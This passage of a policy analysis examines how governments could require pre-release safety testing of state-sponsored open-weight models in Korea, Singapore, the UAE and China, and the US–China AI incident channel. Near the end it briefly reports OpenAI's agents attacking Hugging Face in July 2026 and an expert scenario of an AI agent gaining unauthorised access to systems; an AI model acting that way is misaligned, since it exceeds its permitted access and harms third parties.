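The ministry does not appear to have published a rule requiring teams to release their weights. But when it chose the first five teams, it said they had proposed open-source policies that would let other companies use their models commercially. These proposals probably work much like conditions, because the same ministry judges the next round. LG switched from its own licence in the first round to Apache 2.0 in the second, though it may also have had commercial reasons.

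After the teams had published their weights, a panel of 200 members of the public was due to try the models from 8 to 11 August, and the ministry announced its decision on 18 August. So the Korean state examined these models more closely than most sponsors examine theirs, but only once anyone could download them. The ministry could instead have the teams submit their weights at the end of July, have testers look for dangerous abilities during the judging, and let the teams publish the models that pass after the announcement. In 2026 that would have delayed LG's release by less than three weeks.

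SK Telecom's next model, a planned trillion-parameter successor to A.X K2, would be a good place to start. The company says A.X K2 performs about as well as Chinese open models from the previous six months, including GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. A.X K2 went through four rounds of post-training, the further training that follows the main run, to assess the quality of its answers, its stability and its efficiency, according to Herald Business' *SK Telecom unveils 688-billion-parameter AI model ahead of government evaluation*. None of these measures dangerous abilities. SK Telecom is also working with SK Biopharm on cancer drugs, and it has worked with the defence ministry to make three compressed versions of A.X K1 for the armed forces. The ministry therefore has its own reason to find out how the models fail.

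The ministry may soon rewrite the terms anyway. Money Today (2026) reported that, on the day of the August decision, the ministry said it was considering a major restructuring of the project because of the gap between Korean and frontier models. New terms for the project, or for the separate frontier programme planned for March 2027, could include a pre-release test from the start. Teams would find that easier to accept than a new duty added halfway through a contest.

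### What the Korean companies pledged

Naver and Samsung signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as did TII and G42. SK Telecom and LG AI Research did not sign them, but joined the less demanding Seoul AI Business Pledge. Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, announced that pledge on 22 May 2024 with Korean companies and foreign ones such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promised to work more closely with AI safety institutes and to mark AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*.

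Watermarks do little for open-weight models, because a user who runs the model can often switch them off. The promise to cooperate with safety institutes is more useful. Because of it, SK Telecom and LG cannot easily object to an outside test of their next models as a new idea, although they never agreed to wait for the result before publishing.

Naver published its safety framework within months of the Seoul summit, probably because the pledge called for such a document. The framework covers loss of human control and misuse, and commits Naver to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rises sixfold.

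The contest appears to have had more influence on the models themselves. It rewarded companies for building large models without foreign components, and for doing well on benchmarks and with judges. The state supported Naver, which had both signed the pledge and published a framework, for about five months, then dropped the company over the origin of an encoder. There is no sign that the ministry gave Naver any credit for the framework. A developer that watched the first round would have concluded that publishing one neither hurt nor helped a company's chances.

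### The AI Basic Act and Korea's safety institute

Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. According to the OECD, it merged 19 bills into one law that supports the AI industry and provides for a national AI committee and a safety institute. The Act requires developers of very large models, whoever funds them, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, to prepare for safety incidents, and to report the results to the science ministry.

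They also do not apply to any of the sovereign models so far, because the government set the threshold by decree at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's. By the usual estimate from active parameters and training tokens, LG would have had to train K-EXAONE 2.0 on about 450 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, roughly 26 times as many as MBZUAI used for its largest K2 Horizon model. SK Telecom's trillion-parameter successor would still need about 350 trillion if its active parameters grow in proportion to its size. K-EXAONE 2.0 would reach the EU's threshold at 45 trillion tokens, which is a lot but conceivable.

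Penalties are small as well. A company that ignores an order to correct a breach risks a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Losing a place in the contest would cost SK Telecom or Upstage far more.

The safety institute opened in November 2024. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, said it was "not a regulatory agency" and would not hinder Korean companies' expansion abroad, Asia Business Daily reported. The institute can test a model if the developer cooperates, but it cannot stop a release. The ministry could give the findings some force by requiring teams to pass the institute's tests before they publish or enter the next round, but it does not seem to have done so.

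Public purchasing is another way to reach developers. According to the OECD, Korea's Public Procurement Service is developing criteria, including risk management and transparency, for AI products. These would give developers a reason to comply only if they hope for public contracts, since an open-weight release by itself is not a sale.

### Agreements with the United States and the UAE

The US signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea in late October 2025, during President Trump's trip to Asia. Under both deals, according to the summary in the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), the countries will coordinate AI exports and strengthen protection of technology. The American testing body, CAISI, and the Japanese and Korean safety institutes will also refocus their partnerships on "metrology and standards innovation" (metrology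 is the science of measurement). The summary does not mention testing models before release or publishing weights.

Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* describes the Korean deal as a non-binding memorandum and lists its AI plans, which include safety standards, data sets, exports and the enforcement of controls on computing power. Part of its appeal in Seoul was unrelated to AI. The US had put South Korea on a list of "sensitive" countries for research, and Asia Business Daily reported that the memorandum eased much of the concern about the listing.

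A shared way of measuring dangerous abilities would help anyone who later had to decide whether to release a model. The two governments have since agreed to form a working group to carry out the memorandum, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal*, and the group could work on tests of the sovereign models. The US would have to persuade Korea, though, because Korea is a close partner under US export law and can import advanced chips without the licences that G42 needs. The US therefore has no routine approval to which it could attach a condition. Japan is in the same position. It also funds open models, including the fully open LLM-jp models of its National Institute of Informatics, so a clause on release would have been relevant there too.

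Korea and the UAE, both sponsors of open models, issued a joint declaration when President Lee Jae-myung visited Abu Dhabi in November 2025. The reported AI plans are mostly about infrastructure. Korea would take part in Stargate UAE, the 1 GW data centre on the Abu Dhabi campus, and the two countries would cooperate on supplying power to such centres. The declaration does not appear to include any promise about the safety or release of models.

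Korea and the UAE are missing an opportunity to test each other's models. Korea has a safety institute in the international network, which the UAE lacks, and the UAE has developers that publish more of their training data and code than the Korean teams do. The two governments could agree that the Korean institute will test the next K2 or Falcon model before publication and that an Emirati team will examine a Korean model. Neither government would then be the only judge of a model it had paid for, and the UAE might trust the Korean institute more readily than a laboratory in Washington. Korean companies want contracts on the campus, which could make their government reluctant to report problems, so the agreement would have to require the tester to share its findings with a third country.

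### What Singapore controls in SEA-LION

AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and then largely turned to adapting models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Its engineers take a published base model, continue its training on text in languages such as Thai, Burmese and Tamil, and then train it to follow instructions in those languages. For the version based on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they used about 200 billion tokens, while Google had used about 8 trillion to train the original model.

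Most of the knowledge in a SEA-LION model therefore comes from a company that Singapore's government did not fund. If Singapore agreed to withhold any SEA-LION model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a version based on Google's Gemma was found to do so, the dangerous knowledge would most likely have been in Gemma already. AI Singapore could withhold its version, but anyone could still download Gemma and use it in English.

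The adaptation can still add some risk. Further training can weaken a model's refusals even if the new text is harmless, and a model that becomes fluent in Khmer or Lao can help people who could not have used the base model. An agreement with Singapore should therefore focus on this added risk. Testers would put the same requests to the base model and the adapted one in each language AI Singapore had added, and AI Singapore would hold back its version if it was clearly more dangerous. Singapore's safety institute could run this test, since it led the network's multilingual exercise.

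Singapore also chooses the base model. AI Singapore could promise to build only on models whose developers published test results before release or gave outsiders access. That might encourage smaller developers to do so if they want a national programme to adopt their models. It would have little influence on Google or Alibaba, and AI Singapore would have to use a weaker model if the developer of the best one for Southeast Asian languages had done neither.

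Chip export controls give Washington little leverage over AI Singapore. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the US, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips abroad. The US could in principle attach terms about model releases to these licences, but AI Singapore would need few processors to adapt a 27-billion-parameter model and could rent them from an American cloud company.

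For versions based on Qwen, a commitment on the base model would have to come from Alibaba or from the Chinese government.

### State-backed open developers in China

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit institute founded in 2018 with support from China's science ministry and the city of Beijing. It has published the weights of Emu3, a model that works with text, images and video, and of BGE, a family of models for searching text. Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 with support from the Shanghai government. It publishes the InternLM language models and Intern-S1, a model for scientific work with 241 billion parameters. The laboratory adapted part of Intern-S1 from Alibaba's Qwen3.

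Neither of them signed the company pledge made in Seoul. Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University and whose investors include several local government funds, did sign it, but had not published a safety framework by December 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory published one in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* defines red lines, which a model must not cross, and yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. The laboratory also tested a range of leading models and reported that none had crossed a red line. It could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

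The Chinese signatory produced no framework, but Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed, produced one without having signed anything. The laboratory has a large group of safety researchers, who may have needed no outside encouragement. The framework does not prove that the laboratory tests its own models before uploading them, but it does mean that foreign governments would find people in Shanghai who already know how to run such tests.

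Chinese law places few restrictions on releasing model weights openly. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public in China. But the 2023 rules exempt research bodies that develop a model without offering it to the public there as a service, and it is at least doubtful that posting weights for others to run counts as such a service. The Chinese authorities could close this gap without a foreign agreement, and could probably already stop a release by BAAI or Shanghai AI Laboratory informally. They have shown little wish to do so, because open models have brought Chinese developers users around the world.

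The US has already used its strongest means of pressure. BIS put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025 and BAAI in March 2025, so exporters need licences to sell them American technology and should expect a refusal. G42 follows American terms because it wants more chips. A Chinese laboratory on the list has nothing to lose by ignoring such terms, and an offer to remove it in exchange for safety tests would meet strong opposition in Congress.

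### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risk directly. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

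US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Only the first agenda item concerns release, and exchanging practices would not oblige anyone to run a test.

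Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the meeting included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump went further and announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Neither government appears to have announced a separate session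 of the dialogue. The leaders are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel is the most concrete result, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports experts' views on how it might work. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on severe physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspected that September's modest results were close to the most that relations currently allow, though he thought talks could still help each side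 understand the risks.

Triolo's scheme suits closed models, whose developers run the systems and keep records. OpenAI could find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and could stop them. If someone in a third country used a downloaded copy of GLM or Intern-S1 in an attack, the model's developers could not detect or stop it, and Beijing might learn of the incident later than the victim. For open models, a channel would be more useful if it carried test results before a model's release, so that the other government could warn hospitals and power companies about the model.

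The planned exchange on testing could lead there. BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts set up in 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. CAISI could compare methods with the association without either side handing over a model. It is doubtful that Washington wants more than that. After Shenzhen, Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. On that view, staying ahead of the next Chinese open model matters more than negotiating over its release.
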